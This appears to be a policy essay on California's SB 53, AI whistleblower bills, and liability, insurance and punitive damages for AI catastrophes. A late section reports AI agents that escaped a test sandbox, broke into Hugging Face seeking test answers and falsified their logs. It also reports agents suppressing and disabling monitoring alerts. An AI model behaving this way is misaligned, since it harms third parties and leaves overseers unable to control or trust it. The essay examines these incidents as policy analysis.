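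Luskin complained that SB 53 requires more than a good-faith belief and so departs from standard whistleblower law. The trade associations, by contrast, worried that the danger test was too subjective. Luskin is mostly wrong about the standard of belief, because "reasonable cause to believe" is already California's general rule and the federal bill she preferred also requires a reasonable belief. Her objection is stronger when applied to what an employee must reasonably believe, because the threshold of 50 casualties is unusual.

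A pure good-faith standard would protect any employee who sincerely believed a claim, however implausible, and checking such claims would take up officials' time. The case for lowering the standard is stronger for SB 53's internal channel, which accepts good-faith reports but does not protect everyone who makes them.

### Going to the press

The Public Press wrote that many well-known AI whistleblowers could have been lawfully fired under SB 53 because of their job titles or because they spoke before any harm occurred. Those behind the "Right to Warn" letter could have been fired simply for going to the public. One of them, former OpenAI employee William Saunders, also testified at a Senate hearing in September 2024. Even his testimony might not be protected, because it is unclear whether Congress counts as a "federal authority" under SB 53.

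The companies' fear of leaks is much more persuasive when employees go to the press, because the Attorney General can keep a trade secret confidential but a newspaper story can't be taken back. An employee who published details of how a model helped to make a pathogen might cause the disaster they feared. Newsom's working group advised people to disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully and give advance notice to those who can fix them.

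Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, propose a compromise for federal law. It would protect an employee who goes public in any of these situations:

- the employee has already reported the problem and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time
- the employee reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to the public
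- the employee reasonably believes that reporting would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence

Classified information would stay outside the protection. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has similar conditions. Federal employees in the United States already have some protection for direct public disclosure, although Gitau and colleagues call such protection unprecedented in the country. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from certain flights.

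The third condition would worry companies most. As long as the Attorney General has no clear power over dangers that break no law, many employees could plausibly argue that reporting to an official would be futile. A legislature that wants to keep disputes out of the newspapers therefore has a reason to give some official the power to act on warnings.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

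Congress has been considering a bill that would settle several of these disputes in the critics' favour. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. One of the Democrats, Chris Coons, had long worried that technology companies know much more than regulators do about the risks of their products, according to the Office of Senator Coons (2025).

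The bill has no threshold for computing power, revenue or casualties. It protects current and former employees and independent contractors who report any of the following:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology

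The last item would help an engineer who finds that thieves could copy a model's weights. Under SB 53, the engineer might have to show a link to a catastrophe to be protected, but under the federal bill the security lapse alone would be enough, even if nobody has stolen anything.

A whistleblower who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the Secretary issued no final decision within 180 days. Like SB 53, the bill shifts much of the burden of proof to the employer, using a standard taken from aviation law.

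Gitau and colleagues read the bill as giving employees at least six years to sue. But the aviation law whose procedures the bill adopts allows only 90 days to file the initial complaint with the Department of Labor, and the bill sets no other deadline for that step. An employee who waited a year might therefore be unable to sue.

| | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report a lawful danger | Covered employees | Employees and contractors, current or former |
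| Size of the danger | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Substantial and specific |
| Violations it covers | Breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law connected with AI |
| Members of Congress as recipients | Unclear | Yes |
| The press as a recipient | No | No |
| Remedies it sets out | Injunctions and attorney's fees, with damages available under other law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs |
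| Can a contract require arbitration first? | Not addressed | No |

The federal bill is narrower than California law in one respect. A developer that skips a test it promised in its framework breaks SB 53 but perhaps no federal law. An employee who reported this would have federal protection only if they reasonably believed the developer had also failed to respond to a substantial danger. The employee would still have California's protections unless Congress had overridden the law that made skipping the test illegal.

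### Its prospects in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley's office reported in June 2025 that 22 groups had written in support of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) judged that the bill met almost all of its criteria for a good AI whistleblower law. But the legislation tracker BillTrack50 showed no Senate action on the bill in the year after it went to committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the protections their best chance of a vote.

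The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years, is another possible route to federal whistleblower protections. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) presents the draft as turning leading state rules on whistleblower retaliation into a national standard. LawAI pointed out in 2025 that the draft's other sponsor, Jay Obernolte, was both the sponsor who introduced the House version of Grassley's bill and the driving force behind that year's attempt to override state AI laws.

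In a December 2025 coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), many of the bill's supporters rejected such a trade, calling federal whistleblower protection "in no way a fair exchange" for the states' authority over AI. They reasoned that if Congress removed state safety duties, employees would have fewer violations to report and no state enforcement to make a report worth the risk. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) similarly called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework proposed so far but harmful overall because of its effect on state laws.

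In September 2026 Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were also negotiating an AI safety bill. LaCasse, citing Semafor, reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that their main motivation was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher. Grassley's bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, and a senator would then have to reintroduce it.

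### What its supporters would change

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to pass the bill, preferably with amendments. They would first delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". The bill as drafted requires an employee to reasonably believe both that a danger exists and that the company has mishandled it. An employer could point to almost any response, such as a meeting about the problem, and argue that the report did not qualify for protection. Courts might need years to decide what "appropriately" means.

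The proposed changes would also cover violations of state AI laws and protect anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, including evaluators who work for an outside organisation and receive no money from the developer.

Other proposals address how AI companies can pressure their staff. The bill prevents an employer from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who has made a protected report, but an employee may be too frightened to report at all. Gitau and colleagues would make it illegal to impose a confidentiality agreement that a reader could reasonably take to forbid reporting. They modelled this on a rule of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission that, according to Sayidali and colleagues, led to an $18 million penalty in one case in fiscal year 2024.

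Double back pay is also a weaker remedy when much of a person's pay is in shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, roughly half of it in equity. They want the bill to mention equity explicitly, because courts have disagreed about whether employees can recover shares they have not yet fully earned. They also propose that foreign employees whose visas depend on their employer be allowed to stay and work while a complaint is pending.

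They would make retaliation easier to prove by presuming that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation unless the employer showed otherwise. California's general employment law already has such a presumption. They would also let courts grant injunctions before a case ends, as SB 53 does.

The penalties are the part of their proposal most likely to provoke opposition. A company could owe up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and a manager who knowingly retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the employee had reported a substantial danger. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine per violation would be $100 million, a hundred times what SB 53 allows for ignoring a safety plan. Companies would take a fine that large seriously, but it would also make managers afraid to dismiss anyone who had recently filed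 a report, including the occasional employee who filed one because they expected to be fired.

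## Can the threat of liability deter a catastrophe?

Anthropic's 2024 proposal relied on the threat of liability to make developers careful. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out in the 1980s when such a threat is enough. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published in 1984, named four things that decide whether lawsuits or safety rules control a danger better:

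- whether the company or the state knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for the harm
- whether victims would in fact sue
- what each system costs to run

Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident, but that the state should directly regulate many serious hazards to health and the environment.

### Knowledge and running costs

A developer knows much more than a state official about what data it used to train a model, what its tests found and what each safeguard would cost. This favours liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to the developer.

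Shavell put this in mathematical form in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). He imagined a regulator that knows how dangerous companies are on average but can't tell them apart, so it has to set one standard for all. That standard is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones. For example, a rule that every developer must test for biological weapons risks for two months would waste the time of a developer whose model is weak at biology, but two months might be too short for one that trained its model on data about viruses.

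The developer's advantage is smaller if it misjudges its own risk. Shavell also considered the case where a regulator knows something about the danger that companies don't, and found that companies that underestimate a risk take too little care. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expected overconfidence to be common among frontier developers because the industry is young and its founders are optimists. A company that underestimates a danger is also more willing to invest heavily in the technology, so the leading companies may be the ones that underestimated the danger most.

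Liability costs less to administer than regulation when accidents are rare, because courts have nothing to do until somebody is hurt, whereas a regulator must write rules and check compliance every year. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* makes this point about very improbable accidents. But the saving would be small for frontier AI because there are few developers to check. California's Department of Justice expected to need only about $2 million a year to enforce an earlier version of SB 53. The larger cost of regulation falls on developers, through tests and delays.

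### A $50 million precaution

A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it too little. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss (the damage multiplied by its probability) is $100 million, so society should want the developer to buy a $50 million precaution that would remove the risk.

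A developer with only $10 billion to lose would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage, so its own expected loss is a thousandth of $10 billion, or $10 million. It would save money by skipping the precaution.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets and a plan for a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility might spend too little on safety, and might also build a plant that nobody should build. Similarly, a developer could release a model whose risks to the public outweigh its benefits.

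In Shavell's model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, to make this sum as small as possible:

*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*

Here *p(x)* is the probability of an accident when the company spends *x*, *q* is the probability that victims sue, *h* is the harm and *y* is the company's assets. If victims sue, the company pays the harm or its assets, whichever is smaller. Society would want it to minimise *x + p(x) × h* instead. The two sums are the same only if victims are certain to sue and the company can pay in full.

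Shavell showed that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence law, where a careful company pays nothing, than under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

To see why, suppose a different precaution costs $40 million and only halves the risk. It is still worth buying, because it prevents $50 million in expected damage. A developer with $60 billion in assets expects to lose $60 million if it does nothing. Under strict liability, the precaution would reduce that expected loss by $30 million, which is less than it costs. Under negligence law, the precaution would eliminate the whole $60 million, so the developer would buy it. A developer with $10 billion in assets wouldn't buy it under either rule.

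This advantage depends on the developer knowing which precautions a court will accept. Otherwise it could spend the $40 million and still lose.

### Developers that could pay in full

If a developer could pay the whole $100 billion and expected victims to sue successfully, it would face the full expected loss of $100 million, so it would buy the $50 million precaution. The judgment-proof objection is therefore weaker for richer developers.

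Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, examined whether frontier developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but most of the start-ups probably couldn't. In early 2025 investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion and OpenAI at $300 billion, but OpenAI had reportedly lost $5 billion the year before. Either company might have had to raise the money from nervous investors.

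Those figures soon went out of date. By early 2026 private investors valued Anthropic at several hundred billion dollars.

Victims could not collect nearly that much, because much of the company's value consists of profits it has yet to earn, and that value would collapse after a catastrophe. But deterrence depends on how much shareholders could lose, and they could lose the company's entire value. The objection is therefore much weaker now for the largest developers, at least for a disaster that costs $100 billion.

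It still applies to smaller developers, to a rich developer that puts its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, and to bigger disasters. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a pandemic that killed a million people would cause a loss of over $10 trillion, far more than Anthropic is worth.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *Litigation and Regulation*, noticed that the judgment-proof problem fits small firms best, yet governments often regulate large firms that could easily pay. They looked for an explanation in the errors that courts make, which can discourage useful activity as well as dangerous activity. There are also several reasons why a rich developer might refuse the $50 million precaution:

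| What the developer believes | Loss it expects | Does it buy the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Victims will sue and win, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | Yes |
| Victims have a 40% chance of winning | $40 million | No |
| The damage would come in five years, and managers discount future losses by 20% a year | $40 million | No |
| The risk is only 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | No |

Victims could easily fail to prove what caused their injuries. Shavell warned that people may not sue if a harm is hard to trace or spread among many victims. A terrorist who had a model's help in making a pathogen might leave no record of it, especially if the terrorist ran an open model on a private computer. Even if a record existed, the developer could deny that the terrorist needed its model's help. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points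 out that a victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI.

Managers may also care less than shareholders about a distant lawsuit, because managers may have left the company by then. Trout asked whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. Trout's gut feeling was that they would not. This isn't strong evidence, and Trout meant it only as an aid to intuition. Trout had already abandoned an earlier view that the industry's main problem was too few assets, because the review of the companies' finances showed that $20 billion is not much compared with what most of the leading developers have.

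Trout now puts more weight on competition for customers. If the $50 million precaution delayed a launch and let a competitor take $100 million in profits, it would cost the developer $150 million, more than the expected loss. Most of that extra $100 million would go to the competitor, so it would not be a loss to society. Even a developer that could pay for every disaster would therefore have reason to skip the precaution. Making each developer pay for its own accidents does not solve this problem, but a rule that delays all competitors equally might.

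Liability cannot deter human extinction, however much money is at stake, because nobody would be left to sue. A developer's staff would have their own reasons to avoid that outcome, but liability would not add to them.

### Compulsory insurance

One remedy is to require developers to buy liability insurance, so that they pay for the risk in premiums before anything goes wrong. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, described a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm. Without insurance, the person expects to pay $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of coverage, the premium is $5,000.

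Insurance also encourages care if the insurer can see what its customer does. If a customer reduces the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.9%, the premium falls by $500, whereas an uninsured person would save only $100. If the insurer can't see the change, the premium stays the same and insurance makes people less careful, because the insurer will pay. Shavell found that in this case it may be better to require a minimum level of assets. But this rule shuts out poorer companies, including some whose work would do more good than harm.

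The insurance market is too small to solve the problem fully. If the developer with $10 billion also bought $20 billion of cover at a fair price, it would expect to pay $30 million in all, and would still refuse the $50 million precaution. Many insurers also don't want to cover AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. A few start-ups are trying to fill the gap with dedicated AI cover, according to LawAI.

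Insurance also cannot replace liability, as Weil and Arnold (2025) told Newsom's working group. A company has no reason to insure against a disaster it would never have to pay for.

### What insurance did in other industries

Some of the best evidence for insurance comes from petrol stations. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, studied leaks from underground fuel tanks over 14 years. When Michigan closed its public fund for clean-ups, station owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks. Leaks in Michigan then fell by more than 20% relative to nearby states that kept their funds.

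Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas rule that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape clean-up costs by going bankrupt. Under the rule, small producers' environmental record improved substantially and they produced less, while much of the production moved to larger firms with better records. These results are close to what Shavell predicted about how much care companies take and about companies that should not be operating.

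Both studies concern accidents that happen often enough for insurers to learn from them. An insurer can look up a tank's age and construction and use thousands of past leaks to judge which tanks are dangerous. Both studies are therefore weak evidence about whether an insurer could price the risk of the first AI catastrophe.

Cyber insurance is a closer but less encouraging comparison. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, companies hid most attacks, so insurers lacked data, and attackers kept changing their methods. After an unexpected surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurers usually judged a customer's security from a questionnaire and set premiums by its revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing. They also supplied lawyers who sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards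 had failed, in case the information came up in court. Schwarcz and Wolff concluded that insurers helped customers limit their liability more than their risk, and they expected the same with AI. They preferred SB 53's approach because its reports could provide the data that insurers lack.

Supporters of AI insurance usually cite nuclear power. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, pointed out that American nuclear insurers employ specialised engineers to inspect reactors. A separate industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, also inspects them. When its warnings about one utility were ignored, the institute took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and this led to the dismissal of the company's top executives.

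Federal law requires the operator of a large nuclear reactor to carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, all operators contribute to a pool that brings the total to roughly $16 billion, which is also the limit of their liability. The Japanese government has put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. Trout defended a cap for AI, arguing that bankruptcy limits liability anyway. A company would therefore still pay more than it otherwise would if the cap were set well above its assets and it had to carry insurance up to the cap.

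The nuclear record doesn't show how much insurance contributed to safety. Operators also need a federal licence and have federal inspectors at their plants, and Trout did not compare insured reactors with uninsured ones. Trout did not claim that insurance could replace regulation. By 2025 Trout favoured one specialised insurer, preferably owned jointly by the developers, which would cover only catastrophes. Unlike cyber insurers, it would have no competitors, so it could insist on thorough inspections without losing customers.

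### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a way to make developers pay for disasters that nobody could compensate for. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his argument, identifies two gaps in current law: victims must prove negligence, and courts can seldom award punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant.

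Weil would close the first gap with strict liability, which courts already apply to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger (*Your AI Breaks It?*). A victim would no longer have to show which precaution the developer should have taken, but would still have to prove that the developer's model caused the harm. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability would raise the total cost of insurance, because many victims already have health insurance and would also pay for developers' liability insurance through higher prices.

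Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes closing the second gap by having courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a model has a 1-in-10 chance of causing an accident that costs $10 million, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss from the disaster is $1 billion, but the developer could never pay $10 trillion. If the small accident happened, a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages. At a 1-in-10 chance, the developer's expected punitive damages would be $1 billion, the same as the expected loss from the disaster.

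The law would have to change a great deal to allow this. California permits punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. The Legislature could change that rule, but not the constitutional limit on the size of awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and here they would be a thousand times as much.

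A court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that had never happened. If it put the chance at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the award would fall from $10 billion to $1 billion. Anthropic doubted that officials could judge such risks before any harm occurred, and a jury would probably find it just as hard. The proposal also does nothing if no small accident happens before the disaster, or if the developer hides that accident.

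Weil also accepts the objection that developers might work hard to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. For example, a developer could train a model to refuse the clumsy requests that lead to minor incidents but leave it just as useful to an expert terrorist. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. This limit is sensible, but it gives the court another hard question to answer.

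By February 2026 Weil had combined these ideas into a framework of strict liability, punitive damages and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Harvard Law School's notice for a talk he gave.

### Liability and a minimum standard together

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should be the main way of governing AI. Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments could regulate properly.

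Shavell's model supports using both regulation and liability in most cases. If companies can pay for all the harm they cause and victims always sue, liability alone works best. If companies can pay very little or victims rarely sue, liability adds nothing to regulation. Between these extremes, the state should set a minimum standard and leave liability in place. The standard can be lower than it would be without liability, because the fear of lawsuits will push more dangerous companies to exceed it. This partly answers Anthropic's worry about bad rules, since a modest standard does less damage if wrong. A developer that could pay for a $100 billion disaster but might escape blame for it falls between the extremes, while only regulation can help with the risk of extinction.

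A penalty imposed before any harm occurs can also deter a company that could never pay for a catastrophe, because the penalty is much smaller and much more likely. Under SB 1047's July 2024 text, a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model faced a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation. Even with only $10 billion to lose, it would have bought the $50 million precaution if the precaution was required and it thought the state would probably discover the violation and win the maximum penalty. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation would add at most $1 million to the $10 million that the same developer already expects to lose, and only if the developer's own framework had promised the precaution.

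## What the first year of SB 53 showed about acting before a harm

A penalty that applies before any harm occurs deters a developer only if the state is likely to find out about the violation. Under SB 53, the state relies mostly on developers for that information, because they write their own safety plans and report their own incidents. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and by July OpenAI had an incident serious enough to test how much the state would learn.

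### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, announced that an intruder had got into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the intruder was a group of its own AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to have no route to the open internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not "to leave the building", a distinction that matters under SB 53.

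No injuries were reported, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. According to Mission Local, it found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. OpenAI let the investigators study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated or fixed the problem.

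Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also got into other organisations' systems. The public learned of these incidents mainly because companies chose to disclose them. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad American requirement to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

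On 10 August the Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told it that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law requires a report only for its four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, resulting in death or bodily injury | No known injury |
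| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no known injury |
| A model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, showing materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

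The words "death or bodily injury" were the main reason OpenAI did not have to report the incident to the state. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its models, which might have been enough to require a report under the July 2025 version of the bill, before legislators narrowed it. A press release from Wiener's office listed "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" among the incidents that companies would have to report. Anyone who relied on that summary would have expected OpenAI to file a report.

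Only the deception clause might have applied, because agents that falsify their logs seem to be deceiving whoever monitors them. Snow may not have known about the logs, because he spoke roughly two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings.

The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's report that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running is therefore probably too broad, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to find out whether the models would escape and cover their tracks. The company could reply that a hacking test invites a model to get around security controls, so some deception was to be expected.

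The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is harder to satisfy. SB 53 lists autonomous cyberattacks among the causes of catastrophe, and agents that can break into one technology company could presumably break into a hospital or a power company. But this attack fell far short of the law's thresholds, and OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably have concluded that it showed no great increase in the risk of one that would reach them. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan later called it "unclear" whether any of the year's incidents met the threshold, which is a fairer summary than Snow's.

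When the law is unclear, the developer first decides whether to report an incident. If it decides not to, the state usually cannot object because it does not know about the incident. The Office of Emergency Services could comment on this incident only because both companies had disclosed it publicly. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 does not require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That limit is sensible for ordinary break-ins by human hackers, but in this case the developer's own models did the hacking.

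The irregular activity in May might have been a more useful warning than the attack. If the law had required OpenAI to report it within the 15-day deadline, the state would have known by mid-June, a month before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. However, legislators would find it hard to define such early signs, since most odd behaviour in a test presumably leads to no harm.

### The enforcement record

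Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework and the required reports on its models, but they can't easily tell whether it follows the framework. The summaries of internal risks that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services are confidential.

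In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the model didn't need those safeguards. The dispute shows a weakness of letting each company set its own standard, because it is harder to show that a company has broken a loosely worded promise. No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December.

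California responded to the Hugging Face attack mainly through older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and had served OpenAI with a subpoena by early October, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco. According to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the suit mainly claims that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large, and that its safety promises were deceptive. The story mentions no claim under SB 53. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reported that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security.

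The difference in remedies may explain the choice. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation but does not specifically authorize the state to seek an injunction. In the nuisance suit, Bonta has asked a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

Opponents of special AI laws could take some comfort that California went to court before a catastrophe without relying on SB 53. But Bonta sued only after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and four months after the attack became public. A court has yet to decide whether careless development of an AI model is a public nuisance. If Bonta loses, the state may have few other legal options.

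The suit also relies on OpenAI's own publications. Bonta cited the company's report in early October that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, and pointed to its "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with it. Whatever the court decides, other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less. A reporting duty that applies to every developer would reduce that advantage.

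### Would SB 1047 have covered the incident?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed the vetoed bill would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The bill's text supports him on reporting. The August 2024 version of SB 1047 required developers to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours about any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of several ways. These ways included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of technical controls. The requirement applied even if nobody was hurt, and it had no exception for tests.

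OpenAI could still have argued that a raid on a website for test answers did not demonstrably increase the risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. It could also have argued that the models were too small or too cheap to be covered, but that seems unlikely because some of its models are among the most expensive in the world.

The dates also support Wiener. If Newsom had signed SB 1047 in September 2024, most of its duties would have applied from January 2025 and its penalties from January 2026, so both would have been in force that summer. The yearly audit requirement would also have begun on 1 January 2026, though OpenAI might not have finished its first audit by July.

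It is much less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Its ban on using a dangerous model inside the company did not apply to training or evaluation, and OpenAI was running an evaluation. The company would have needed an adequate safety and security protocol and the ability to shut the models down. To punish OpenAI, Bonta would have had to show that weak isolation of the test breached one of the company's duties under the bill. If that breach had led to property damage or theft, as it might well have in a break-in, he could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. He could also have asked for an injunction under the bill, without stretching nuisance law.

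SB 1047's 72-hour reporting deadline might not have brought news of the attack much sooner either. Hugging Face had shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own test, and OpenAI announced the connection five days after Hugging Face's statement. The bill would have helped more if the odd behaviour in May had counted as an incident, or if Bonta had used his right to see the full protocol and any audit report.

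Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the bill would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and required companies to take more precautions against losing control of their models. A former OpenAI employee estimated that it would have "sped up state AI policy by about two years". That seems a fair description of what was lost, since officials and auditors would have had some practice by the summer of 2026.

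### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law. It wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents, and to require better cybersecurity throughout development.

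OpenAI's request was narrower than it sounds, because it defined a serious incident as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face attack, and the word "could" might cover a failed attempt. It would not cover agents that switched off their own developer's monitoring, because no third party would be involved. OpenAI disclosed that problem about six weeks later. A law using OpenAI's definition might therefore not have required a report when models were becoming able to attack others unobserved.

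The change is still significant, because a company that had wanted to leave the most serious risks to the federal government was now asking a state to regulate how it trains and tests its models.

### Newsom's new recommendations

Newsom moved further than OpenAI did. When Mission Local asked his office about the veto after the attack, a spokesperson said SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But updating it is slow because any change to its thresholds or definitions needs a new law. Americans for Responsible Innovation had made this criticism eight months before the attack in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025).

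On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He also asked four outside experts for advice, including Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies how to regulate AI.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations the administration published on 18 November. The state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards, and independent testers should check models during training, development and use. Officials should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successors without human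 input.

Other recommendations concern how the state would learn of a danger. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a story by CalMatters, lists a 48-hour deadline instead of 15 days for reporting critical safety incidents, licences for auditors, and disclosure of how much computing power a developer uses to automate its own research. The state would use the shutdown power if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong.

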